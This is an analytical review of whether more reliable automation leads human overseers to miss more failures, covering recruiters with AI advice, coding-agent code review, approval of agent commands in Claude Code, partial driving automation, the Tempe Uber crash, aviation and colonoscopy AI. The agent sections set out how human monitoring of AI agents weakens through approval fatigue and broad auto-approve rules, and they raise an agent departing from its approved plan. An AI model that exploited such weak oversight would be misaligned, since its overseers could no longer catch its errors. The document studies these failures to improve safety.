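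Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people whose only task was monitoring caught failures very efficiently, so such people might miss as few as 5 per cent when failures are common. Suppose they miss 66 per cent when failures are as rare as in the near-perfect condition. More failures will then escape unless the failure rate falls more than 13-fold. The 5 per cent is invented and the 66 per cent comes from a different task, so this calculation only suggests where to look for a reversal. The best test would take people who monitor very well when failures are common and measure what they miss when failures become rare.

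### When an aid is worse than none

An aid can also become more reliable and still not be worth having. In a 2007 review of studies of diagnostic aids, which tell people whether something is wrong, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon found that aids less than roughly 70 per cent reliable could be worse than no aid.

People can do worse with a poor aid than with none if they rely on it for problems they would have caught themselves. An overseer misses more problems with an aid if q × m exceeds the share she would miss on her own, where q is the share of problems the aid misses and m is the share of those that she also misses. Suppose she would catch 80 per cent of problems unaided, but catches only 30 per cent of those the aid misses. She then does worse with the aid if 0.7 × q exceeds 0.2, which means a reliability below about 71 per cent.

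These invented figures happen to give a threshold close to the one Wickens and Dixon found, but the threshold depends on the overseer. If she catches 95 per cent of problems unaided but only 30 per cent of those the aid misses, the aid has to be about 93 per cent reliable before it helps. False alarms would raise the threshold further. An upgrade can therefore reduce harm and still leave a system that does worse than people alone, as with Koopman and Osyk's test cars.

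### How far the results apply

The automation in these experiments failed far more often than most systems in real use. At 87.5 per cent reliability, the gauges in the 1992 experiment still needed the participant's help every five minutes on average, and even the near-perfect automation failed twice in 40 minutes. By contrast, the pharmacy's program proposes one wrong dose every other day after its first upgrade. The elasticity between 56 and 87.5 per cent reliability is therefore a poor guide to the elasticity between 99 and 99.9 per cent, and could be too high or too low. But the bound on how far harm can rise holds at any level of reliability.

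The sessions were also short. The 1992 participants spent two hours in total on the simulation, long enough to form habits of attention but too short to show skills fading over months. Bailey and Scerbo found that monitoring deteriorates with experience, so even three sessions may be too few to show how people eventually behave.

Many participants were students or other novices, and nobody came to harm when they missed a failure. Professionals may show the effect too, since Merritt and colleagues report complacency among experts. Professionals may start with a much lower miss rate than novices, so laboratory results could understate the risk of a reversal among very careful overseers. But professionals have more reason to keep checking, so their miss rate could rise less as automation becomes more reliable.

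Competing work has a large effect in these experiments, but researchers decide how much of it to assign. Merritt and colleagues describe two failed attempts to eliminate complacency by moving the automated task to the centre of the screen. Participants apparently gave priority to their manual tasks wherever the gauges were. An organisation that wants to apply the laboratory results should therefore compare both its system's reliability and its overseers' other duties with those in the experiment.

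### The lumberjack effect

The *lumberjack effect* is the claim that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. A pharmacy program that flags unusual doses has a low degree of automation, one that proposes every dose has a higher degree, and one that also fills the bottles has the highest of the three. All three could have the same failure rate, so the effect is not evidence about reliability, though it is easy to mistake for it.

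In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their 2014 meta-analysis, which tested the effect across 18 experiments. Higher degrees of automation (DOA) improved performance and reduced workload while the automation worked. When it failed, people with more automation performed worse, and they also had poorer situation awareness.

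There was less evidence for the harm from failures than for the benefits. Only nine of the experiments measured how well people took over after the automation failed, and in five of these, a higher degree of automation made them worse at it. Performance dropped most when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. The meta-analysis compared the rank order of conditions within each experiment, so it doesn't show how much worse people became.

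Reliability and degree of automation often rise together, because organisations give more authority to systems that rarely fail. Suppose the pharmacy's old program proposes doses and gets 1 per cent wrong, and the pharmacist misses 10 per cent of its errors. The new one fills the bottles itself and gets 0.5 per cent wrong, but she now misses 30 per cent of its errors. The number of wrong doses that reach patients rises from 10 to 15 in every 10,000. The change in her job caused this rise, but the hospital might conclude that the better program made her complacent. If she still checked each proposed dose and missed 10 per cent of errors, five wrong doses in every 10,000 would reach patients.

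#### A challenge from a nuclear plant simulation

Jamieson and Skraaning challenged the lumberjack effect in 2019, using professional operators in a realistic simulation of a nuclear power plant. The operators tested the plant's pressure relief system manually or with one of three degrees of support from a computerised procedure system. During the tests, a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation handled the failure no worse than the others, and on the researchers' measure they had better situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers" of complex systems.

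In their reply, Wickens and his colleagues objected that the valve had failed, not the procedure system. This objection is strong because the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself stops working or gives bad advice, and a procedure system that keeps working might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. Jamieson and Skraaning also did not measure routine performance, so they could not test whether gains in normal operation come with worse performance after a failure.

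The reply's other objections are less decisive. The experiment measured situation awareness by asking operators which plant readings were important, not what those readings currently were, so it may partly have measured general knowledge of the plant. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference, but that is not evidence that a difference exists. Operators' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation. Wickens and his co-authors thought these ratings deserved more weight, but the ratings may reflect what operators expect of automation as much as how it affected them.

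Wickens and his co-authors defended their model but accepted that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they called the evidence for such settings ambiguous. The lumberjack effect therefore has reasonable support in simplified tasks, mostly performed by students, but remains unproven for trained crews. Jamieson and Skraaning provide some evidence that a higher degree of automation need not make crews worse at handling faults in the plant, so long as the automation keeps working. But they varied how much the automation did, not how often it failed, so their result doesn't show whether a more reliable version of the same system would reduce harm.

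## Evidence from people using AI recommendations and agents

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave professional recruiters the same task with AI advice of differing accuracy. He reported that recruiters with the better AI judged candidates less accurately, but his tables support only the weaker claim that a much better AI brought almost no improvement in their judgments.

### A model in which better AI leads to worse decisions

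In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter decides whether to interview a candidate who is either suitable or unsuitable. An AI gives the candidate a score s between 0 and 1, and the parameter a sets how informative the score is. At a = 1, the score is random. As a rises, suitable candidates' scores concentrate near 1 (their density is a × s^(a−1)), and unsuitable candidates' scores concentrate near 0 in the same way.

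The recruiter can accept the verdict the score indicates or investigate. Investigating always reveals the truth but reduces her utility by C, where a correct decision is worth 1. So she investigates whenever the chance that the AI's verdict is wrong exceeds C.

If half the candidates are suitable, the AI alone is wrong at a rate of q = 2^(−a). The recruiter accepts its verdict when the score lies within s* of either end of the scale, where

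s* = r/(1 + r) and r = (C/(1 − C))^(1/(a − 1))

The share of wrong decisions is then (s*)^a. The table shows the results for C = 0.1, meaning an investigation costs a tenth as much as a wrong decision. The last column is the combined cost of investigations and wrong decisions.

| AI's failure rate (q) | Applications investigated | Miss rate (m) | Wrong decisions | Total cost per 100 applications |
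|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (random) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10.0 |
| 25% | 80% | 4% | 1.0% | 9.0 |
| 15% | 49% | 11% | 1.6% | 6.5 |
| 10% | 32% | 15% | 1.5% | 4.7 |
| 5% | 16% | 19% | 0.9% | 2.5 |
| 1% | 3% | 24% | 0.2% | 0.5 |

With a random AI, the recruiter investigates everything and makes no mistakes. As the AI improves, she investigates less, so wrong decisions rise to about 1.6 per cent before they fall again. Accuracy is lowest when the AI is good enough to rely on but still makes a fair number of errors. The total cost falls with each row of the table, as expected for an overseer who knows the failure rate and bears all the losses. A firm that suffers from wrong decisions but doesn't pay for the recruiter's effort could still prefer the 25 per cent version to the 15 per cent one.

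Dell'Acqua also proves that a recruiter who underestimates the AI makes more accurate decisions, because she investigates more. Both results depend heavily on the assumption that investigating always reveals the truth. If it doesn't, he expects a J-shaped curve, where accuracy still dips at first but a good enough AI beats an unaided recruiter.

### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual rates, which averaged $40.25 an hour, and offered a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter judged 44 applications for a job that required mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew which candidates were above the threshold.

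Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to a perfect AI, an AI that was right about 85 per cent of the time, one that was right about 75 per cent of the time, or no AI. Software engineers had written the two imperfect AIs for an earlier experiment. Recruiters with an AI learned its accuracy from the instructions. They judged four applications alone and eight with their AI, learning the right answer each time, and then judged the 32 that counted. After dropping 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, he had 5,184 decisions to analyse.

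The table adds his estimate of each AI's effect to the average for the group without AI.

| Group | Followed the AI | Seconds per application | Clicks per application | Correct decisions | Confidence-weighted score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20.2 | 8.1 | 72.3% | 7.08 |
| 75% accurate AI | 53% | 30.2 | 8.7 | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| 85% accurate AI | 74% | 18.8 | 8.2 | 74.4% | 7.16 |
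| Perfect AI | 85% | 18.8 | 8.1 | 84.8% | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Both groups clicked to open sections of an application about equally often, so recruiters with the weaker AI looked at about as much information but took longer over it.

Recruiters with the weaker AI looked for longer, but their decisions were little better. They were right 1 percentage point more often than recruiters with the better AI, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time (p = 0.52) if the two AIs were equally helpful. The headline result is based on the confidence-weighted score, on which the weaker AI's group was ahead by 0.21 points out of ten (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with more control variables).

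Dell'Acqua calculated that score from each decision and the recruiter's confidence in it. A right decision earned 10 points if the recruiter was extremely confident and 6 if the recruiter was not confident at all, so two groups that made identical decisions could get different scores. Confidence may matter if somebody ranks the candidates later, but a firm that only wants to know whom to interview should care more about whether the yes-or-no decisions were right.

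The p-value for that result implies that moving from the 75 to the 85 per cent version changed recruiters' accuracy by roughly between a loss of 4 percentage points and a gain of 2. The better AI made ten fewer errors per 100 applications, but the recruiters using it made at most about two fewer. This is good evidence that the better AI improved recruiters' accuracy little, if at all, and it may have reduced it slightly.

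The results don't follow the model's curve, though. Under the model, recruiters without AI should have been among the most accurate, but they were the least accurate. They were presumably trying but were wrong on more than a quarter of applications, so the model's assumption about investigation fails badly here.

Jason Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, used accuracy figures that match the paper's to argue that the recruiters were the problem. The weaker AI was right 75 per cent of the time on its own, and the recruiters who used it did no better. The better AI was right 85 per cent of the time on its own, but the recruiters who used it were right only 74 per cent of the time. The better AI alone would have matched the group with perfect advice and beaten every other group, so Collins would remove people from simple predictions like this one.

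He also pointed out that the two descriptions of the AI differed in wording as well as in a number. One AI was described as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the other as performing "well" and making "some". Any of these words could have changed how closely recruiters looked. Collins suspects that the difference in accuracy would not replicate but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

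Some accounts of the paper overstate its findings. Recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better on both measures than recruiters with no AI, though by too little to rule out chance. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, says they made worse decisions. The weaker-AI group's lead over the group without AI was about 3 percentage points in both halves of the main task, although Mollick wrote that recruiters with the weaker AI improved their skills and the paper's abstract says something similar.

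### Using good advice too little

The recruiters with the perfect AI knew it was right more than 99 per cent of the time. They still rejected its advice on about 15 per cent of applications, and every rejection was a mistake. Experienced recruiters rejected its advice more often, and the perfect AI raised their accuracy by 11 percentage points, compared with 17 for less experienced recruiters.

Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found the same waste in the laboratory. People judged whether a signal was present, either alone or with an aid that was 60, 85 or 96 per cent reliable. Only the two more reliable aids improved their performance. Bartlett and McCarley then compared people's performance with the best they could have achieved by giving the aid its proper weight. People came close to that ideal with the 60 per cent aid but fell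 far short of it with the more reliable aids, because they gave the advice too little weight.

People who habitually ignore advice lose more accuracy as the advice gets better. Suppose a person working alone is right 75 per cent of the time. If she ignores an aid that is right 60 per cent of the time, she loses very little, since her own judgement is better. If she ignores an 85 per cent aid, she gives up at least 10 percentage points of accuracy, and with a 96 per cent aid she gives up at least 21.

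This looks like the opposite of overreliance, but it can flatten the returns to reliability just as well. The earlier formula for wrong outcomes, q × m + (1 − q) × h, can be rearranged as

wrong outcomes = h + q × (m − h)

Making the system more reliable cannot bring the rate of wrong outcomes below h, the overseer's error rate when the system is right, unless people also override correct outputs less often. Suppose h is 10 per cent and m, the overseer's error rate when the system is wrong, is 50 per cent. Cutting the system's failure rate by nearly three quarters, from 15 to 4 per cent, then reduces wrong outcomes by just over a quarter, from 16 to 11.6 per cent.

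In the extreme case, the overseer ignores the system. If the tasks the system fails on are no harder for her than the others, m equals h, and upgrading the system changes nothing. Overreliance affects m instead. The same person can have both problems, accepting one wrong recommendation and overruling a correct one a minute later.

Both appear to have happened in the recruiter data. If the follow rates and accuracies in the table refer to the same yes-or-no choices, they determine m and h for each group. With the weaker AI, recruiters missed about 5 per cent of its errors and overrode 31 per cent of its correct recommendations. With the better AI, they missed 48 per cent of its errors and overrode 22 per cent of its correct recommendations. Escaped failures would then have risen from about 1 to 7 per 100 applications, a clear reversal, while needless overrides would have fallen from about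 23 to 18.

These figures are hard to believe. Recruiters who were right only 72 per cent of the time when working alone could hardly have caught 95 per cent of the weaker AI's errors. A recruiter who ignored that AI and whose mistakes were unrelated to the AI's would have agreed with it 61 per cent of the time, more often than the 53 per cent in the table. To settle the matter, Dell'Acqua would have to report decisions separately for right and wrong recommendations. This would be worth doing because a fall in needless overrides could hide a large rise in missed errors.

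People may underuse good advice partly because they underestimate its reliability. In an experiment by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), reported in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, all participants worked with automation that was right 75 per cent of the time. Those who were told it was 60 or 75 per cent reliable underestimated its reliability, while those who were told 90 per cent made more accurate estimates. One explanation is that people expect automation to be perfect, so they give each error too much weight.

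In their own experiment, 36 students sorted shapes with an aid that was right 82 or 50 per cent of the time, or with no aid. Even correct advice did not make the students more efficient, on a measure based on response speed. The shapes stayed on the screen while the students decided, so they could always judge for themselves. Underuse is probably most common in tasks like this, where people can form an opinion in a second or two. When checking is slow or competes with other work, as in the flight simulations, people have more reason to rely on the system.

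### When an update moves the errors

Overseers also learn where a system fails. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that this knowledge can make a more accurate update harmful. If the new version errs where the old one was dependable, people keep trusting it there and the team does worse.

Suppose the pharmacy's program gets 100 doses wrong in every 10,000 prescriptions, and all 100 are for children. The pharmacist has noticed this pattern, so she checks children's doses carefully and barely looks at the rest. She catches 90 of the errors, and the other 10 reach patients. An update then halves the errors to 50, but 20 are for children and 30 are for adults with kidney disease. She catches 18 of the children's errors and none of the adults', so 32 wrong doses reach patients.

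Although the pharmacist works as hard as before and the new version is twice as reliable, three times as much harm gets through. The harm comes from the 30 prescriptions that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, so an upgrade that only removed errors could not have caused it. The hospital could find these cases before installing the update by running both versions on the same past prescriptions. Comparing overall error rates would not reveal them. The loss may be temporary, since the pharmacist can learn the new pattern of errors, but only if somebody discovers the adults' wrong doses and tells her.

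The advice in the 2019 study was a simple choice, such as whether a product was defective. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) studied generative AI, which often fails at things people find easy and succeeds at things they find hard. They asked whether people rely on such a tool less when it makes errors where they don't expect them.

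In one experiment, 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. One, three or five of the attempts failed, always on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned them 50 cents. A higher bid gave them a better chance of getting the tool.

The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly between errors on easy diagrams (23 cents) and errors on hard ones (25 cents). An exploratory analysis did find an effect of difficulty among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI. After five errors on easy diagrams, they bid 9 cents less than people who followed the subject closely.

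The more relevant result for reliability gains is that bids changed little with the number of errors. A participant who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 or 25 cents, from the most to the least reliable tool. The actual bids fell short by 18, 11 and 4 cents, so people undervalued the most reliable tool the most, much as Bartlett and McCarley's participants did. Bidders had to write their own prompts and may have expected to do worse than the demonstration, but that would have lowered all three bids by the same proportion, whereas the shortfall was proportionally largest for the most reliable tool. They also saw only ten examples, so it was reasonable to adjust their bids only partly to the demonstrated success rate.

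People who barely notice an improvement in a system will not relax their supervision much because of it, but they will also gain less from tools they could safely use. The experiment measured how much people would pay to use the tool, not how many of its errors they would miss, so it cannot confirm or refute the result about updates.

### Checking a coding agent's work

A coding agent writes and edits programs by itself, and the user reviews the result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people each used one to complete six short Python tasks. On two tasks the agent's code was correct, on two it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and on two it had a defect that the tests did not detect. Participants were told in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

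Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, so they missed 61 per cent. They rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed. Time spent was a better guide than confidence to whether they had resolved the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they had and 5.8 minutes on those where they had not.

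Few of the misses came from a failure to check at all. Of the 43 unresolved defects:

- 6 got past people who ran only the required tests
- 23 got past people whose extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code
- 5 got past people who tested for a plausible but different problem
- 5 got past people who produced evidence of the defect and misread it
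- 4 stayed in the code although the participant had recognised them

In one task, the agent's code kept a running total of a member's charges but ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance should come to zero, but rerunning the example never would have.

If most of a reviewer's checks could not have revealed the defect, she loses little by dropping them when the agent improves, and her miss rate has less room to rise. By the bound given earlier, an upgrade that cut silent defects by at least 40 per cent could not let more of them past these participants, unless people used the agent more or the remaining defects did more damage. A skilled reviewer could lose more by dropping checks, since advanced programmers resolved 57 per cent of silent defects and beginners 17 per cent, though the groups had only seven and six people.

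People resolved 28 per cent of silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had turned out. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they chose better ones and understood the results more often. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

A visible failure may help people resolve silent defects only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is suggestive at best because it comes from only six people. The agent also started with a defect in two out of three tasks, and people may behave differently when an agent fails once in a hundred tasks.

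### Approving an agent's actions

Many agents ask for permission before they act. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user to approve each command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests, but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes for a whole piece of work.

An approval rate of 97 per cent is not enough to tell whether users over-rely on the AI. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect overseer would approve 99.9 per cent. The 3 per cent that users reject could include every dangerous command or none of them.

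Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They rejected the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6 per cent. They caught about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

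Catches fell steeply, but the miss rate rose only from about 83 to 95 per cent, a relative increase of about a seventh, because it was already so high. With overseers like these, a safer agent would bring nearly its full benefit. If it issued dangerous commands at least 14 per cent less often, it could not get more of them approved than before, assuming equal use and equal damage per command.

The testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so developers at work may do better. Anthropic also had a reason to publish a low figure, because it was announcing that an automated classifier would replace most of these requests. It reported that the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The decline over a session also has several possible causes, since a tester who had seen 50 harmless requests was more tired than one who had seen five and had better reason to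 expect the next to be harmless.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call this "approval fatigue". They present no new data but describe shortcuts that experienced developers take. Some treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and some assume code is correct once it passes its tests. The high rejection rate for plans fits the first shortcut. Reading one plan closely is a better use of time than reading 50 commands, but it offers no protection if the agent then departs from the plan.

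Many users stop answering permission requests. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 nearly half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. At the approval stage, users catch none of the errors in the commands that these settings let through, so the agent's safety depends on its own failure rate and on what the user notices afterwards.

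Reliance grows with experience. An earlier Anthropic study of Claude Code found that new users approved every action automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, The Decoder reported. By about 750 sessions, users did so over 40 per cent of the time, according to Blockchain News. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the study as reprinted by The Greek Courier, notes that Claude Code asks for manual approval by default, so part of the increase may just be people adjusting the settings to their taste.

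Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent for new users, according to Blockchain News. This may reflect a change in how people supervise more than in how much, because a user who approves every command can stop a bad one by refusing it, while a user who lets the agent run has to interrupt it. The figures don't show whether experienced users catch more or fewer of the agent's mistakes.

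Interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, a drop of 39 per cent, according to The Greek Courier's reprint. This could mean that the agent needed less correcting, which would be good news. But if its failures fell by only 20 per cent, for example, staff were correcting a smaller share of them than before. The number of interventions alone can't show which explanation is right.

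## Evidence from driving, aviation and medicine

Organisations seldom record the failures that their overseers miss, but they do record crashes, insurance claims and cancers. These records can show whether total harm fell as automation improved. Total harm can fall even when people over-rely on the automation. For example, airline crews have sometimes over-relied on their autopilots during decades in which flying became much safer. Driving and medicine also show signs of overreliance, but nobody has convincingly measured its effect on total harm in either field.

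### Partial driving automation

Partial automation keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, has studied whether it reduces crashes. IIHS (2024) reported that Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 8 per cent fewer claims for damage to other vehicles. Adding Nissan's partial automation brought no further reduction. BMWs with warnings and braking had 13 per cent fewer such claims, and those with adaptive cruise control had 25 per cent fewer, but partial automation again brought no statistically significant further reduction. An earlier IIHS report on Teslas found that the one benefit of adding Autopilot was fewer claims for damage to the insured car.

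Insurance claims are an imprecise measure of how automation affects crashes, because they don't show whether the automation was on or what kind of road the car was using. Most drivers switch it on only occasionally. Suppose one claim in ten comes from the kind of driving in which people use it. If automation halved those crashes or increased them by half, total claims would fall or rise by only 5 per cent, a change the data could easily miss.

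Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore examined police reports from 17 states and counted only crashes that partial automation might prevent. Rogues that had it ran into the car ahead 62 per cent less often than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features. Rogues with everything except lane centring did so 54 per cent less often, so partial automation was associated with a further drop of about a sixth. But the apparent benefit was the same on fast roads as on slow ones, where drivers have little reason to use the feature. It was also largest in the dark, and Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights. Cicchino concluded that something other than the automation probably explained the difference.

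These studies compare cars with and without partial automation, not more and less reliable versions of it, so they can't show the effect of making the automation more reliable. They found no clear benefit, which could mean that the automation drives well but makes drivers inattentive, or that it hardly affects crashes at all. The cars date from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may do better.

Automatic emergency braking has a much better record. IIHS's *Advanced driver assistance* reports that versions able to recognise pedestrians cut pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent. With emergency braking, the person drives and the system brakes if they fail to react. With partial automation, the system drives and the person has to take over when it fails, when they may have had nothing to do for an hour. The contrast suggests that the driver's role matters a great deal, however reliable the system is.

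Koopman expects drivers to relax about one capability at a time, as each proves reliable. He argues that a car that stops at most traffic lights may be more dangerous than one that never stops at them, because the driver of the second car knows he has to stop it himself. He adds that a drive can turn fatal within a few seconds, while a driver who has stopped paying attention may need tens of seconds to understand what is happening. He offers no measurements, but if he is right about the timing, inattentive drivers already miss nearly every urgent failure, so the next reliability gain should bring almost its full benefit.

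It is also hard to tell from crash records whether automation leads people to take more risks. If someone lets the car drive him home drunk, the records don't show whether he would otherwise have taken a taxi or driven himself.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and video.

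| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Keeps changing the classification, and discards her earlier positions each time | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises the emergency, but holds back braking for one second and gives no alert | Looks up at about 1 second |
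| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gently | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |

Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The delay made the ride smoother but left emergencies to the safety driver without alerting her to them. Uber's system also switched off Volvo's own collision-avoidance features during testing.

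An attentive driver could probably have prevented the death. Investigators found that the driver would have had two to four seconds to detect and avoid the pedestrian if she had been watching the road, according to SouthGATV's *Feds blame distracted test driver in Uber self-driving car death*. The car was 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before impact, travelling at about 45 mph. With the hardest braking the road allowed, it needed about 73 feet to stop. If the driver had taken a second and a half to react, the car would have travelled another 98 feet before braking and stopped about 70 feet short of the pedestrian. With only two seconds, she could not have stopped in time, but she could have slowed down or swerved.

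The Uber safety driver was streaming a television show. *Death By Uber 4*, Green's critique of the investigation, calls the loss of vigilance inevitable after 72 routine completions of the test route. Those completions were weak evidence that the car was safe, because a car that makes a dangerous mistake on one loop in 25 could still complete 72 loops without making one.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against "automation complacency" as contributing factors. Green objects that this mainly blames the driver for a lapse that the job made likely. Uber made such a lapse more likely by no longer putting a second operator in the car and by rarely reviewing how its drivers behaved, even though a camera recorded the driver.

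The crash fits the valley of degraded supervision that Koopman and Osyk described a year later, but a single crash cannot show where such a valley lies or whether Uber's earlier software had been safer. Later crash data could not have isolated the effect of supervision either, because Uber changed both the supervision and the software after the crash. It brought back the second operator, began monitoring drivers' attention in real time, and changed the software to keep a record of an object's earlier positions and to brake hard even when it could no longer avoid a collision.

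### Aviation

Airliners crash far less often per flight than they did in the early decades of jet travel, and automation took over much of the flying during the same period. This is the strongest case that better automation continues to improve safety. Crashes are hard to hide, airlines know how many flights they operate, and the record is long enough to include pilots who have flown automated aircraft for their whole careers. If better automation had made crews so careless that total harm rose, we should have seen it in the accident rate by now.

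Pilots did over-rely on automation during this time. Gouraud and colleagues describe the crash of an Eastern Airlines jet. Its crew were preoccupied with a red light in the cockpit and didn't notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was slowly descending. The review also cites an analysis of American incident reports where over-reliance was suspected, and 77 per cent of those reports involved a probable failure of vigilance. Like other figures from incident reports, that is not a miss rate. Gouraud and colleagues also list the loss of manual skills among the drawbacks of automation.

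Harm can fall even when people over-rely on automation, because the automation rarely fails. Gouraud and colleagues write that people tend to overtrust systems that fail once in ten million hours. But even if crews missed every failure, they would miss only one in ten million hours. Overtrust in such a reliable system can do little damage in total, although it may be disastrous on the flight where the system fails.

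Automation is only part of the reason flying has become safer, since engines, weather forecasting, air traffic control and crew training improved over the same decades. In some accidents, the automation does what the crew told it to do. Before the crash at Mont-Saint-Odile in France, the pilots selected the wrong units for the descent, and the plane came down far more steeply than they expected. A more reliable autopilot would have followed the same wrong instruction, but a display that showed the units might have helped.

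Several features of airline flying may not carry over to other kinds of supervision. For example, airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators, so their practice doesn't depend on how often the real autopilot fails. Most drivers, pharmacists and programmers don't get this kind of practice.

Airliners also have two pilots, and the second can reduce the benefit of upgrading the autopilot. Suppose an old autopilot fails 1,000 times over some period and a new one fails 100 times over the same period. Each pilot misses 10 per cent of the old one's failures and 30 per cent of the new one's. A pilot flying alone would miss 100 failures before the upgrade and 30 after it. If two pilots' lapses are independent, both miss the same failure 10 times before the upgrade and 9 times after it. The second pilot helps a lot with either autopilot, but with two pilots the upgrade achieves almost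 nothing. The chance that both miss a failure is the square of the chance that one does, so tripling each pilot's miss rate makes a joint miss nine times as likely, which nearly cancels the tenfold drop in failures.

In practice, pilots' lapses aren't independent. The whole Eastern Air Lines crew were distracted by the same light. If each pilot misses 20 per cent of failures and their lapses are independent, 4 per cent of failures will be missed by both. But if each still misses 20 per cent overall and a shared distraction takes up both pilots' attention during 10 per cent of failures, about 11 per cent will be missed by both.

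A crew at cruising altitude often has minutes to deal with a problem, while the safety driver in Tempe had seconds. The extra time helps only if someone notices the problem, and in the Eastern Airlines crash nobody noticed a slow descent until it was too late.

### AI assistance in colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. *Computer-aided detection* marks suspected polyps on the screen as the camera moves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* whether doctors who regularly use computer-aided detection become worse at finding adenomas without it.

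Four Polish clinics introduced the AI at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients examined without AI afterwards. A drop that large would seldom occur by chance alone, and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

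On days with AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 25.3 per cent of 734 patients. Across all patients in the period after AI was introduced, with and without it, the rate was 24 per cent. In a study of that period alone, AI would have appeared to raise detection by about 3 percentage points. But detection with AI was about 3 points lower than the same doctors' rate before they had it, although this difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group have grown used to having it.

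#### Did the AI cause the decline?

All four clinics adopted the AI, so the study had no comparison group to show whether detection would have fallen anyway. Poland also suspended its national bowel-screening programme in January 2022, midway through the study, and the number of examinations then rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that a heavier workload might explain the decline.

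The workload may have risen less than these numbers imply, because the suspension freed capacity the clinics had been using for screening. A bigger problem is that the patients changed, because the clinics took more people from their waiting lists. The records give no reason for the examination in more than a third of cases, so the researchers could only partly adjust for this. The two clinics with the highest initial detection rates also saw the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

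Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months. He thought they might have changed their habits instead. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), offers some evidence on this. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the results beside the Polish ones. The Norwegian figures count patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so only the changes are comparable.

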